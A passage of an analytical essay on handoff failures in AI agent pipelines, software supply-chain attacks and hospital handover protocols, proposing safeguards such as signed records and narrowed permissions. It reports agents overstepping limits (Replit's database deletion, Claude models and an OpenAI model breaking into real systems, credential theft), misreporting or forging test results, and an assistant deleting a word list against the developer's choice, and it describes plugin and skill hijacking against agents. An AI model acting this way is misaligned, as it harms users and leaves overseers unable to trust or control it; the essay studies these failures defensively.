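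AI agents have similar problems with plugins. Marketplaces can approve one exact version of a plugin, identified by a fingerprint calculated from its contents. In September 2026, researchers at the security company AIR showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the approved version but never checked that they had received it. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code.

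Even a perfect review before each approval could have failed to protect users, because Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically. An attacker could have replaced a harmless plugin with a malicious one without the user doing anything. Trent reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw, Google withdrew Gemini CLI instead of fixing the flaw, and Microsoft had not yet released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its finding. AIR sells products that protect against such attacks, but the fixes support its finding.

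Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents, can also change after people adopt them. Some marketplaces fetch them directly from GitHub. *Context Matters* (2026) explains that if a skill's owner renames their account, an attacker may be able to recreate the repository under the old name. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the malicious version then arrives as a routine update. AIR counts 925 hijacked skills that were already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. It presents the hijackings as research into how easily repositories can change hands, so the figures don't show how often criminals hijack skills.

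Attackers can exploit some add-ons without taking over a repository. Red Hat (2026) warns that a plugin may connect an agent to a tool server at a fixed address. Whoever runs that server can change its responses without releasing a new version of the plugin or going through another review.

In the vendor example, the equivalent would be for the security team to approve one version of the summary and the executor to send a later one. The planner's statement that security had approved the summary would be true. This resembles Sun and colleagues' handoffs that cited an earlier approval in place of a current one.

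The table classifies each case by its main failure.

| Case | What the receiver relied on | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| event-stream | The package's earlier reputation | Outdated approval |
| SolarWinds | The company's signature | Unverified transfer |
| XZ Utils | A trusted maintainer's release | Unverified transfer |
| tj-actions | A version label | Outdated approval |
| axios | The maintainer's account | Stolen credential |
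| TanStack | The usual release process | Unverified transfer, then stolen credential |
| npm Trusted Publishing | A repository's name | Outdated approval |
| Plugin4Shell | An approved version | Unverified transfer |
| Hijacked skills | A repository's address | Outdated approval |

Eight of the nine cases involved an unverified transfer or an outdated approval, and the ninth, axios, depended on a stolen credential alone. But these cases are famous partly because they were unusual. Researchers found the npm flaw and Plugin4Shell, so those two show only what attackers could have done.

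### Counting attacks by entry point

Niloy collected 999 incidents but divided them almost equally among five types, each making up 18.5% to 22.4% of the total. That balance is useful for testing software that classifies attacks, but it means the dataset can't show how common each type is or whether the famous cases are typical. The dataset also has no category for stolen accounts.

*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) lists 107 attack methods and links them to 94 real incidents. The number of methods reflects how finely the researchers divided them more than what attackers prefer.

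The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) also keeps a public list, the *Catalog of Supply Chain Compromises*. It aims to cover many kinds of attack rather than every attack, so it probably underrepresents common methods. It also lists the 2021 attacks on the npm packages ua-parser-js, coa and rc under "Malicious Maintainer", whereas Santos-Grueiro counts all three as cases of stolen credentials. A researcher who relied on CNCF's labels would wrongly blame the maintainers, who were victims of these attacks.

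*SoK* (2024) sorts 183 incidents by whether attackers compromised an account or key, a resource such as a build service, or a step such as the build itself. This is closer to a count by entry point, but some attacks fit more than one category, such as stealing a key to exploit an unverified transfer. The totals would therefore depend on which part of the attack the researchers labelled.

Counts of malicious packages suggest that many attackers never tamper with an existing project. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) examined 4,456 reports of malicious code from 2017 to 2025 and found that 1,155 of the packages (25.9%) had names closely resembling those of popular libraries. In these cases, the registry delivers the package the user requested, but the user requested the wrong one. That looks more like a bad decision during the work than a faulty handoff. However, a lookalike that nobody installed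 counts as much as event-stream in these figures.

Malicious skills seem to follow a similar pattern. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills (86.3%) offered a harmless-looking task but told the user or agent to install something else first. Attackers who do this don't need to hijack a skill that people already trust.

For attacks on packages that already had legitimate users, the best count comes from Santos-Grueiro, who analysed npm malware warnings from April 2023 to September 2026. Attackers had published 4,229 malicious versions of 1,654 established packages. But these came from only 33 incidents, 17 of which were waves that hit at least three packages in quick succession. The other 16 incidents involved one package each, so the waves account for

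1,654 − 16 = 1,638

packages, or 99%. By package, nearly everything happened in waves. By incident, waves make up about half.

Only 289 of the attacked packages (17.5%) had provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack, so provenance could have given a warning for at most those packages. Attackers published 119 malicious versions (2.8%) through the project's own trusted publisher, as they did with TanStack. TanStack's 84 versions probably make up most of these, so there may have been few separate attacks of this kind.

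The census usually records how attackers published but not how they got in, so none of these datasets shows what share of attacks begin with a stolen credential, an unverified transfer or an outdated approval. Stolen credentials are almost certainly more common than the table of famous cases suggests, because worms depend on them and hit many packages.

### What stolen credentials say against the handoff view

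Stolen credentials are a problem for the handoff view because an attack that uses them can succeed even when every transfer works as designed. An attacker could log in as a member of the security team and approve the summary in the vendor example. The planner would pass on the approval accurately, the executor would confirm it in the permission system, and the file would be sent. Neither clearer instructions between the agents nor the authorization check that Sun and colleagues tested would help.

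A stolen credential lets an attacker in, but the malicious release gets through because nobody verifies the transfer. In the terms used for agent failures, the theft is the fault origin and the transfer is an escape point. An attacker who can publish a package but can't change its public source has to release something that doesn't match that source. Someone who builds the source independently and compares the result with the release could notice the mismatch, provided the build gives the same output every time. According to SLSA, such a comparison would also have revealed the altered TanStack packages, even though their provenance was valid.

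The 12 incidents that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed give a rough idea of how much a stricter transfer could achieve. In six of them, the attacker had stolen only a publishing token, a secret that lets software publish on someone's behalf. In the other six, the attacker controlled the maintainer's whole account. Blocking token uploads to these packages would have stopped 20 of the 41 malicious releases, but not the 21 that came from stolen accounts. An attacker with the whole account might also be able to turn off the restriction.

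The record therefore supports part of the handoff view. **Receivers often checked who had sent something when they needed to know whether it matched what somebody had approved.** A signature, an account or a repository's name helps identify the sender, but it confirms the match only if nobody has misused it and nothing has changed since the approval. However, this is mainly evidence about where malicious changes get past checks. The changes often began with a stolen password, a dishonest maintainer or a compromised build system.

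Agents make these transfers more frequent. Bloom Security, which sells protection against such attacks, found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's, Adebayo reports. Suppose (the rate is invented) that one installation in 100,000 is malicious and that installations are independent. A developer's computer with 350 a month has 4,200 in a year, so the chance of at least one malicious installation is

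1 − (1 − 0.00001)^4,200 ≈ 0.041

or 4.1%, compared with 0.8% for the typical computer. Neither figure requires agents to be any worse than people at choosing packages.

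## What incident reports on AI agents show

Incident reports describe failures that nobody arranged, often in ordinary work with no attacker involved. In experiments, researchers choose the task and often plant the fault. But incident reports leave out failures that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting.

### What developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 projects between September 2024 and April 2026. A model read each session and picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed candidates that the conversation didn't support, which cut the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

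| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% |
| Misunderstood the request | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Misused a command or tool | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one episode can involve several problems. When agents misreported their work, they typically claimed success too early, for example by announcing that a deployment had worked when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. In 27.6% of these episodes, the agent had also broken an instruction, often while reporting that it had met the condition the instruction set.

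The table has no row for handoffs, and the method would have hidden most handoffs between agents. The researchers merged subagents' output into the turns of the agent that called them, so an instruction lost between the two would look like one agent's mistake. Handoffs from developer to agent are easier to see in the causes the model assigned. Unclear or incomplete instructions contributed to 15.4% of episodes, and context lost from earlier turns to 4.3%. Even if both count as handoff failures, they account for at most 19.7%. But the model couldn't determine a cause in another 26.9% of episodes, and its cause labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

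Tang and colleagues also report that problems became less frequent per developer message between February 2025 and April 2026, while misreporting grew as a share of those problems. Misreporting may still have become less frequent, because there were fewer problems per message overall. Its larger share may also partly reflect a change in how people used agents. Misreporting made up 26.7% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.4% in code editors, and the command-line sessions came mostly from later months. Within each group, the rise in misreporting's share wasn't statistically significant.

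An episode entered the data only if a developer objected or made a correction, so the data exclude most mistakes that agents caught themselves. This partly explains why, of the 1,504 episodes resolved within the conversation, agents fixed only 3.0% without prompting, while 91.5% required the developer to object.

### What users reported as safety failures

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 GitHub issues (public bug reports and complaints from users) for 13 AI coding projects. Three models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use. Agents broke explicit instructions in 40.4% of these failures, destroyed data or code in 24.5%, and bypassed access controls in 18.3%.

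False reports fall under three of Al Hasan and Biswas's headings. Agents made unsupported claims about their work in 86 incidents, forged evidence such as test logs in 53, and presented unsafe or unverified work as sound in 50. The two researchers add these up to 189 incidents, or 34.6% of the total, but an incident can have several labels, so the number of separate incidents may be lower.

The two studies agree fairly well on what agents do wrong and disagree enormously on how much harm results.

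| | Tang and colleagues | Al Hasan and Biswas |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Session logs | Public issues |
| Cases | 16,118 | 547 |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 40.4% |
| False reports | 22.6% | At most 34.6% |
| Damage that was hard or impossible to reverse | 0.07% | 27.4% |

**Irreversible damage is about 400 times as common in the public issues as in the session logs.** Claude Code is common in both collections, so different agents probably don't explain the gap. A developer whose agent misunderstands a request can correct the agent in the chat, and probably won't file a public report unless something serious happens. The two scales also differ. For example, Al Hasan and Biswas counted $2,400 in wasted cloud costs as irreversible harm, while Tang and colleagues looked for damage to code, projects and outside systems.

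Only 11 episodes in the session logs caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation or deleting work the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history.

Two of the public issues show that an earlier fault can last longer when an agent falsely reports that it has finished or stops without reporting. In one, a developer told an agent to add code to a live system without modifying anything that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent claimed to have undone the change, but it was still there. The agent had also added a component without checking that the component would run on that system, which caused a crash and an emergency rollback.

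In the other incident, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data and did not warn the developer about the price. The job looked finished, and the developer discovered the mistake six months later from the bill.

### Messages that agents treated as permission

Some reports describe agents acting as if a message gave them more authority than it did. Tang and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated a developer's question about the code, or a request to explain it, as permission to change it, even though the message had arrived intact.

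In one issue collected by Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer was building a filter to block offensive usernames, which required a list of offensive words. The coding assistant proposed removing the list, the developer selected "no", and the assistant deleted it anyway. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the model's safety training overrode the developer's answer. The software around the model may instead have passed on the answer incorrectly, which would make this a handoff fault. Public issues rarely include the internal records needed to tell which happened. When the researchers examined 15 incidents to separate the two causes, they attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it.

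In a third case, an agent relied on a file of project notes that was eight days out of date. It concluded that a working login system was broken and proposed deleting the code and rebuilding it. The notes were a handoff from earlier work, and the agent should have trusted them less because of their age. Unlike the executor in the vendor example, this agent could have checked them against the current code.

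Neither study presents these as attacks, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness. If an agent treats whatever it reads as an instruction, anyone who can give it text to read gains some of its authority.

### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, it had run unauthorised commands. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) adds that the agent reportedly created 4,000 fictional users and generated false test results to hide its actions. The paper also blames the people involved for weak processes and system design.

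The freeze was a blocker, like the missing approval in the vendor example, so the fault probably began with a decision during the work. An agent without permission to delete live data couldn't have caused this loss, however it interpreted the freeze.

The false test results point to a problem with completion, but it's unclear how much they contributed to the incident. They may have led people to trust the agent with the database if it produced them before the deletion, but could only have delayed the discovery if it produced them afterwards. Both accounts are second-hand, so they are weak evidence of the order of events and even weaker evidence of whether the agent meant to hide anything.

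### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a more detailed, first-hand account of four incidents in the company's own testing. Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet, and they broke into real systems.

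*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes the three cases that Anthropic disclosed first. One model got into a company's production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information, according to *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (Xinhua, 2026).

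By the earliest-step rule, this is one of the clearest handoff faults in the incident reports. Xinhua attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, Irregular. The models then received a false description of their surroundings and, like the executor in the vendor example, worked from someone else's error.

Unlike that executor, the models had evidence to check it against. Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. A more cautious model could have stopped at that point. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

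A separate test suggests that correcting the false description might not have been enough. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions on the live internet. That test and Anthropic's differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show how much the false description contributed. In both tests, the models were deliberately run without safeguards against hacking.

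Anthropic's investigation also looked finished before it was. The company searched about 141,000 test records and disclosed three incidents on July 30, but the search had missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found those records in August while preparing material to hand over to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

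### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed several government websites in unauthorised ways and apologises for its response. Gibson (2026) quotes much of the statement in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

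OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare portal, ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI reports that the model was still looking for the original figures throughout, and says it has found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government found the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

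The breach began during the work, when the model treated a missing statistic as a reason to go beyond its authority. In its account, OpenAI doesn't attribute the breach to a lost instruction or a false report. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a similar but smaller incident, in which a coding agent met an authorisation error, searched the developer's computer for credentials and used them without asking permission. Restrictions on internet access could have contained the Medicare agent even if it had made the same decision. OpenAI has since tightened such restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

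Handoffs between people did go wrong afterwards. The following dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 | The model gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the access |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
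| September 11 | Staff read the email |
| September 15 | Services Australia notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI's warning email arrived 84 days after the breach. The company took about two months to notice the access and nearly four more weeks to send the warning. It said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The agency needed an early handoff of those findings, even though the work was unfinished.

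The email then went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and another 11 days passed after the first reading before anyone asked for details. A message with the right information can still fail as a handoff if the recipient doesn't act on it quickly. This left the agency unable to investigate or protect its systems for longer than necessary, though it didn't cause the breach.

### Where each fault began

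The table sorts these cases by where the fault began and by one place where someone could have stopped it. A question mark means the available accounts leave the entry uncertain.

| What happened | Where the fault began | Where someone could have stopped it | Type of stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted a live database | Decision to run unauthorised commands (?) | Access to the database | Permission |
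| Claude models entered real systems during tests | Misunderstanding about internet access | Network block, or the models' response to signs that the systems were real | Permission, or step within the work |
| OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal | Decision to go beyond published statistics | Limits on internet access | Permission |
| OpenAI's warning came late | Slow detection, then a decision to finish investigating first | Early notice to a security contact (?) | Handoff |
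| Agent crashed a live system | Changes made against instructions or without checking | Comparison of the changed files before release | Completion point |
| Agent bought an oversized database | Failure to check the size of the data | Review of the price before accepting the setup | Completion point |
| Assistant deleted a word list | Refusal ignored by the model or lost by the software (?) | Block on editing after a refusal | Permission |
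| Agent proposed replacing a working login system | Outdated project notes | Comparison of the notes with the current code | Handoff |

Several of these faults began with an agent's decision during the work, but the Anthropic incidents and the outdated notes began with bad information someone else had supplied. Permissions are the most common point at which the harm could have been stopped. That partly reflects the choice of cases, since an agent that breaks into a system or deletes a database has by definition done something that tighter access could have prevented. Permissions wouldn't have helped with the oversized database, because the agent was allowed to create one.

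Most of these incidents could also plausibly have been stopped at more than one point. The developer whose system crashed could have restricted which files the agent could edit, which would move that case from the completion category to the permission category. The entries show what could have helped, but counting them can't identify the weakest part of a pipeline.

### Why quiet failures go missing

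An invented example shows how much reporting can distort the picture. Suppose 1,000 agent runs include 100 quiet false successes and five destructive actions. Users report 2% of the false successes and 80% of the destructive actions. The record then contains

100 × 0.02 = 2 false successes

5 × 0.8 = 4 destructive actions

Destructive actions make up two-thirds of the reports but less than 5% of the failures. Anyone who used these reports to decide where to add checks would neglect completion, where failures were far more common.

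Real data suggest a gap of this kind but don't establish its size. Misreporting appeared in about 3,640 of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, or roughly one episode for every six sessions. Yang and colleagues checked a random sample of reports, regardless of whether anyone had objected, and found an unfaithful claim in 37.2% of them. The first figure is per session and the second is per report, and the second includes minor errors. But a session can contain several reports, so many false ones probably go unchallenged. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out problems that developers silently fixed or worked around.

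Coding incidents may also make failures seem easier to notice than they are in other fields. Reid and colleagues point out that software errors tend to surface quickly because programs can test the output, whereas checking legal work requires a qualified person. A false claim that a contract contains no unusual terms might go unnoticed until there is a dispute.

Even dramatic incidents can go unnoticed until someone looks for them. Two of the first three organisations affected by Anthropic's tests didn't know about the access until Anthropic told them. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and OpenAI found the Medicare access while reviewing old records after that incident. If a company has disclosed no incidents, its agents may be safer or it may not have searched.

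Investigators can also introduce bias by naming only the last barrier that failed, which is usually the easiest to identify and repair. In Anthropic's tests, that barrier was the isolation from the internet. An account that named only that barrier would leave out the misunderstanding that left the connection open and the models' disregard for signs that the systems were real. The bias can favour any of the three positions, depending on which barrier came last. If a reviewer approves an agent's faulty work, investigators may blame completion for a fault that began with a bad plan.

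A search that doesn't depend on complaints avoids some of these problems. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, including those of subagents. Software flagged 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. However, it relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models, and they may share blind spots. It also looked for unauthorised access to outside systems, so it would have missed an agent that falsely reported finishing an ordinary task.

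## How to make handoffs safer

Handoffs fail in different ways, and a fix for one problem may not help with another. Information can be lost, as when an orchestrator omitted the field name `file_data`. A condition can become a formality, as the security approval did. Content can change after someone has approved it, as in the attack on tj-actions. An agent can also receive more authority than its part of the task requires.

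The evidence for these fixes is uneven. Hospital tests of ways to prevent lost information have included thousands of patients, while the case for limiting agents' authority rests mostly on engineering arguments.

### Fixed formats and read-back in hospitals

A fixed format reveals some omissions that would go unnoticed in free text, because a missing item leaves an empty field. In read-back, the receiver repeats the main points so that the sender can correct any mistakes. According to Shahian's *I-PASS handover system* (2021), read-back is routine in aviation, the military and nuclear power but uncommon in healthcare.

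I-PASS, a programme for doctors handing over patients, combines a fixed list of items with a read-back. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, which is the read-back, where the receiver restates what they heard.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of the I-PASS handoff programme covering 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine hospitals. The researchers counted errors at each hospital for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, then counted again during the same six months a year later.

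| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm from care | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

The main objection is that the study had no control group, so anything else that changed at the hospitals could have caused the improvement. The nurses who looked for errors also knew whether the programme had started, although the doctors who classified the errors did not. The researchers point out that unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the patients were simply healthier in the second period. But if another safety campaign had been running at the same time, it would also have reduced preventable harm without changing unpreventable harm.

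The improvement was also uneven. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. Without the hospital where they fell most, the overall reduction would have been 17%. Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors before the programme, barely changed.

### What randomised trials found

Shahian discusses a trial in six pediatric intensive care units in Argentina that switched to I-PASS at different times, in random order. Staff passed on more of the required information with I-PASS, but the rate of preventable harmful events was the same with and without it, at 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital. The confidence interval for the change in that rate ranges from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase.

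Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018), in *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, tested a different format in Vancouver. They randomly assigned nine hospital teams to receive 45 minutes of training and nine to continue as usual. The trained teams handed over about a third more patients, but reviewers found errors in the care of 4.8% of those patients, compared with 4.1% in the other group. Only 20 patients in total had errors in their care, too few to detect a moderate benefit or harm.

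AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* reports on a third trial, in eight intensive care units. Staff felt better prepared for their shifts after training in a standard handoff, but patients did not spend less time in intensive care or on ventilators.

Shahian still considers the evidence for I-PASS overwhelming. Intensive care units are already unusually careful, so their other safeguards may recover information lost in a poor handoff. Staff who know that a trial is about handoffs may also improve theirs before their unit switches to I-PASS. If the first explanation is right, a better format helps less where later checks are already good.

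Most of the remaining evidence has the same weakness as the nine-hospital study. *Daily handover in surgery*, a review of 41 studies, found that 92.7% of them compared results before and after a change. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) also compared results before and after 32 hospitals introduced I-PASS. The share of spoken handoffs with a good read-back rose from 31% to 83%, and the harm that doctors attributed to poor handoffs fell by 47%. But the doctors who reported the harm worked in the programme, and several of the researchers hold shares in a company that teaches I-PASS.

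**Structured handoffs consistently pass on more information, but the evidence that they prevent harm is much weaker.**

Agents can adopt the format and the read-back but not the rest of I-PASS, which includes workshops, practice sessions and feedback from senior doctors. The hospital studies can't show how much the format achieves without that training and feedback.

Read-back would probably have helped with the lost field name. If the subagent had replied with the field names it planned to use, the orchestrator could have corrected them, because the orchestrator's own instructions included the right name. Read-back would have helped less in the vendor example. The planner had written that approval could follow later, so it would have confirmed this when the executor repeated it. The executor would have had to read the instructions back to the reviewer to expose the mistake.

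### Asking a question before the work moves on

AgentAsk, a tool from Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), sends a clarifying question only when a message between agents seems to need one. A small model checks each message and determines whether to send a question, where to send it and how to word it. The researchers first trained the model on examples from a stronger one, then used reinforcement learning to reward questions that resolved the issue and penalise asking too often.

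They based the design on 824 cases in which messages between agents had gone wrong.

| Type of error | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | An agent passes on a wrong or malformed result as if it were sound | 36.8% |
| Data gap | The message leaves out a detail, such as a unit or a condition | 29.1% |
| Referential drift | Agents use the same name for different things, or different names for the same thing | 27.3% |
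| Capability gap | The task goes to an agent that isn't suited to it | 6.8% |

Lin and colleagues treat all four types as handoff errors, but a wrong result in a message often comes from the sender's own work. Only data gaps and referential drift clearly begin in the message under the earliest-step rule, and together they make up 56.4%.

Adding AgentAsk to four multi-agent systems raised their average scores by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points across five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Using GPT-5 to generate the questions instead raised scores by 4.40 to 4.69 points, but at a much higher cost. The table shows the results for one of the systems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

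| | Correct answers | Extra time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 93.26% | – | – |
| AgentAsk | 94.86% | 8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 asking | 95.10% | 29% | 34% |

AgentAsk eliminated about 24% of this system's wrong answers on GSM8K, but only about 9% on MATH, a much harder benchmark. This is likely because asking questions can recover missing details but can't give an agent abilities it lacks. Asking more often doesn't necessarily help. Without the penalty for frequent questions, the system was slower on a programming benchmark and its accuracy was 2.2 points lower.

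These results may not hold for current models, because the agents doing the work used GPT-4o-mini, which is far less capable. AgentAsk also adds another model that looks at the work, so some of the gain may come from that extra review rather than from asking questions at handoffs.

A question also has to reach someone who knows the answer. In the vendor example, the planner's instructions look complete, so AgentAsk might not generate a question. If it did, the question would have to go to the reviewer or the security team, because the planner would probably repeat its mistake.

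### A handoff record for the vendor example

Free text makes it easy for a requirement to turn into a suggestion. A record with separate fields for each part of the blocker makes this harder. The planner's handoff to the executor could look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get the redacted summary to the vendor by 5 p.m. on Friday, if policy allows |
| Evidence and sources | Policy requires a security review before external sharing (sharing policy, section 4). No approval on file for version 9c7 of the summary (approval register, checked Thursday at 10:42) |
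| Stop status | **Do not send** |
| Prerequisite | Security approval of version 9c7 |
| Owner | Security team. Nobody else can approve or waive the review |
| Fallback | Request approval and warn the employee that the deadline is at risk |
| Not done | Nobody has compared the summary with the original file to check for missed customer names |

The stop status is the field that would prevent the wrongful send. In repair experiments by Sun and colleagues, restoring it was enough to end forbidden actions. When they restored the blocker's other three parts without it, 7.0% of runs still ended in a forbidden action. When they left out any one of the other parts instead, no runs did.

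The blocker's sources let the executor check the planner's statements, and its last field keeps the executor from assuming that someone has already looked for customer names.

However, a planner can still fill in the form inaccurately. If it treats approval as a formality, it could write "OK to send" under stop status. The harness should copy the blocker from the reviewer's finding and prevent the planner from editing it. Only an approval from the security team should clear it. The planner could still write the goal and arrange the rest of the work.

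### Signing what each stage received and produced

A good record doesn't help if the file changes after the security team approves it. in-toto, an open system for protecting software supply chains, addresses this problem. CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment* explains that a project's owner writes a "layout" that sets out the steps, who may carry out each one, and how the files from one step connect to the next. In the vendor example, it could work as follows:

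1. The company signs a layout with two steps, redaction and security review. The layout names who may sign for each step and requires the file that leaves redaction to be the one that enters the review.
2. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the files they received and produced. The record identifies each file by its fingerprint.
3. Just before the executor sends anything, software checks that the right people signed both records and that the fingerprints match from one step to the next.

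Suppose someone edits the summary after the review. The records would then look like this:

| | File received | File produced | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | 4a1 | 9c7 | Redaction agent |
| Security review | 9c7 | 9c7 | Security team |
| About to be sent | e05 | – | – |

The security team approved 9c7, but the executor is about to send e05, so the software blocks it. The software would also block the file if the security team had never reviewed it, because the second record would be missing. Even if the planner called the approval a formality, the security team's signature would still be missing.

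A successful check proves that the holders of the right signing keys signed for every required step and that the file didn't change between steps, but not that anyone did a step well. A security reviewer who approves the summary without opening it produces the same kind of record as one who reads every line.

It also can't detect a change made during a step by whoever is authorised to perform that step. In the SolarWinds attack, the compromised build system could have signed an accurate record showing clean source code going in and an altered program coming out.

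The project's specification, *in toto spec*, also assumes that no two developers will introduce a vulnerability by working together or falling for the same deception, and that the owner has designed a sensible set of steps. It compares only file contents and ignores details such as timestamps and access permissions.

Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (*In-Toto*, 2019) assessed in-toto against 30 past supply chain attacks. Those cases can help find gaps, but the attackers weren't trying to get around in-toto, so the cases can't show how well it would resist an attacker who was.

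Agents usually rewrite what they pass on, which makes their handoffs harder to check. The planner's instructions are supposed to differ from the reviewer's findings, so comparing their fingerprints would be pointless. A signature can show that the planner's message reached the executor unchanged, but not that it was true. Signing therefore works best for things that shouldn't change in transit, such as files, approvals and blockers.

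### Passing on less authority

If every agent in the vendor example uses the employee's login, each of them can do anything the employee can. With narrowed delegation, each agent receives only the permissions it needs for its part of the task, and can pass on only permissions it already has. For example:

| Who | Permission to send files |
|---|---|
| Employee | Any project file to any vendor, with security approval |
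| Planner | This summary to this vendor, with security approval |
| Reviewer | None |
| Executor | Version 9c7 to this vendor, once, before 5 p.m. on Friday, with security approval |

In the language of sets, where ⊆ means "is contained in", the rule is

executor's permissions ⊆ planner's permissions ⊆ employee's permissions

Each delegation can add conditions but can't remove them. If an employee needs security approval to send a file, the planner and executor agents working for that employee need it too, even if the planner tells the executor to skip it.

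The software that sends the file should check these permissions again at the moment of sending, because the security team could withdraw its approval after the planner writes the instructions. This check happens outside the model, so it works even if the executor misreads its instructions.

Narrower permissions also limit the damage from an attack. Someone who took control of the executor could send one approved file to one vendor, instead of any file to anyone. But an attacker who logged in as a member of the security team could still approve the wrong file. Agents may also find ways around a limit, like the coding agent that took a developer's credentials without permission. Narrower permissions therefore work only if the agent can't get broader credentials.

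The software also has to identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. Otherwise it can't apply different limits to the planner and the executor or record which of them acted. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the remaining gaps in infrastructure. OAuth, a family of standards that many web services use to manage access, already provides part of the technology, including a way for a program to exchange one access token for another with fewer permissions.

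### When someone else runs the next agent

A company can impose all these measures on its own agents, but not on everyone else's. Reid and colleagues organise their framework of risks and controls around this problem, with three tiers based on how much governance the agents share. The table applies the tiers to the vendor example.

| Tier | Example | What the company can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The company runs the planner, reviewer and executor | Formats, permissions and checks for every agent |
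| Federated governance | The vendor's agent collects the file through a platform that both companies use | Rules for its own agents, plus whatever the platform requires of everyone |
| Open environment | An unfamiliar agent asks for the file over the internet | Only what its own agents accept, send and refuse |

In the second tier, the company could limit by contract what the vendor's agent does with the summary, but it would depend on the vendor or the platform to enforce the contract. In the third tier, there may be nobody to enforce any limits. The last handoff the company fully controls is therefore the most important place to check the file.

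The framework is meant to help companies work out which controls are available to them and when they depend on others. Reid and colleagues describe their list of risks and controls as selective. The framework also doesn't replace experiments that measure how much each control reduces failures.

### What these measures cost

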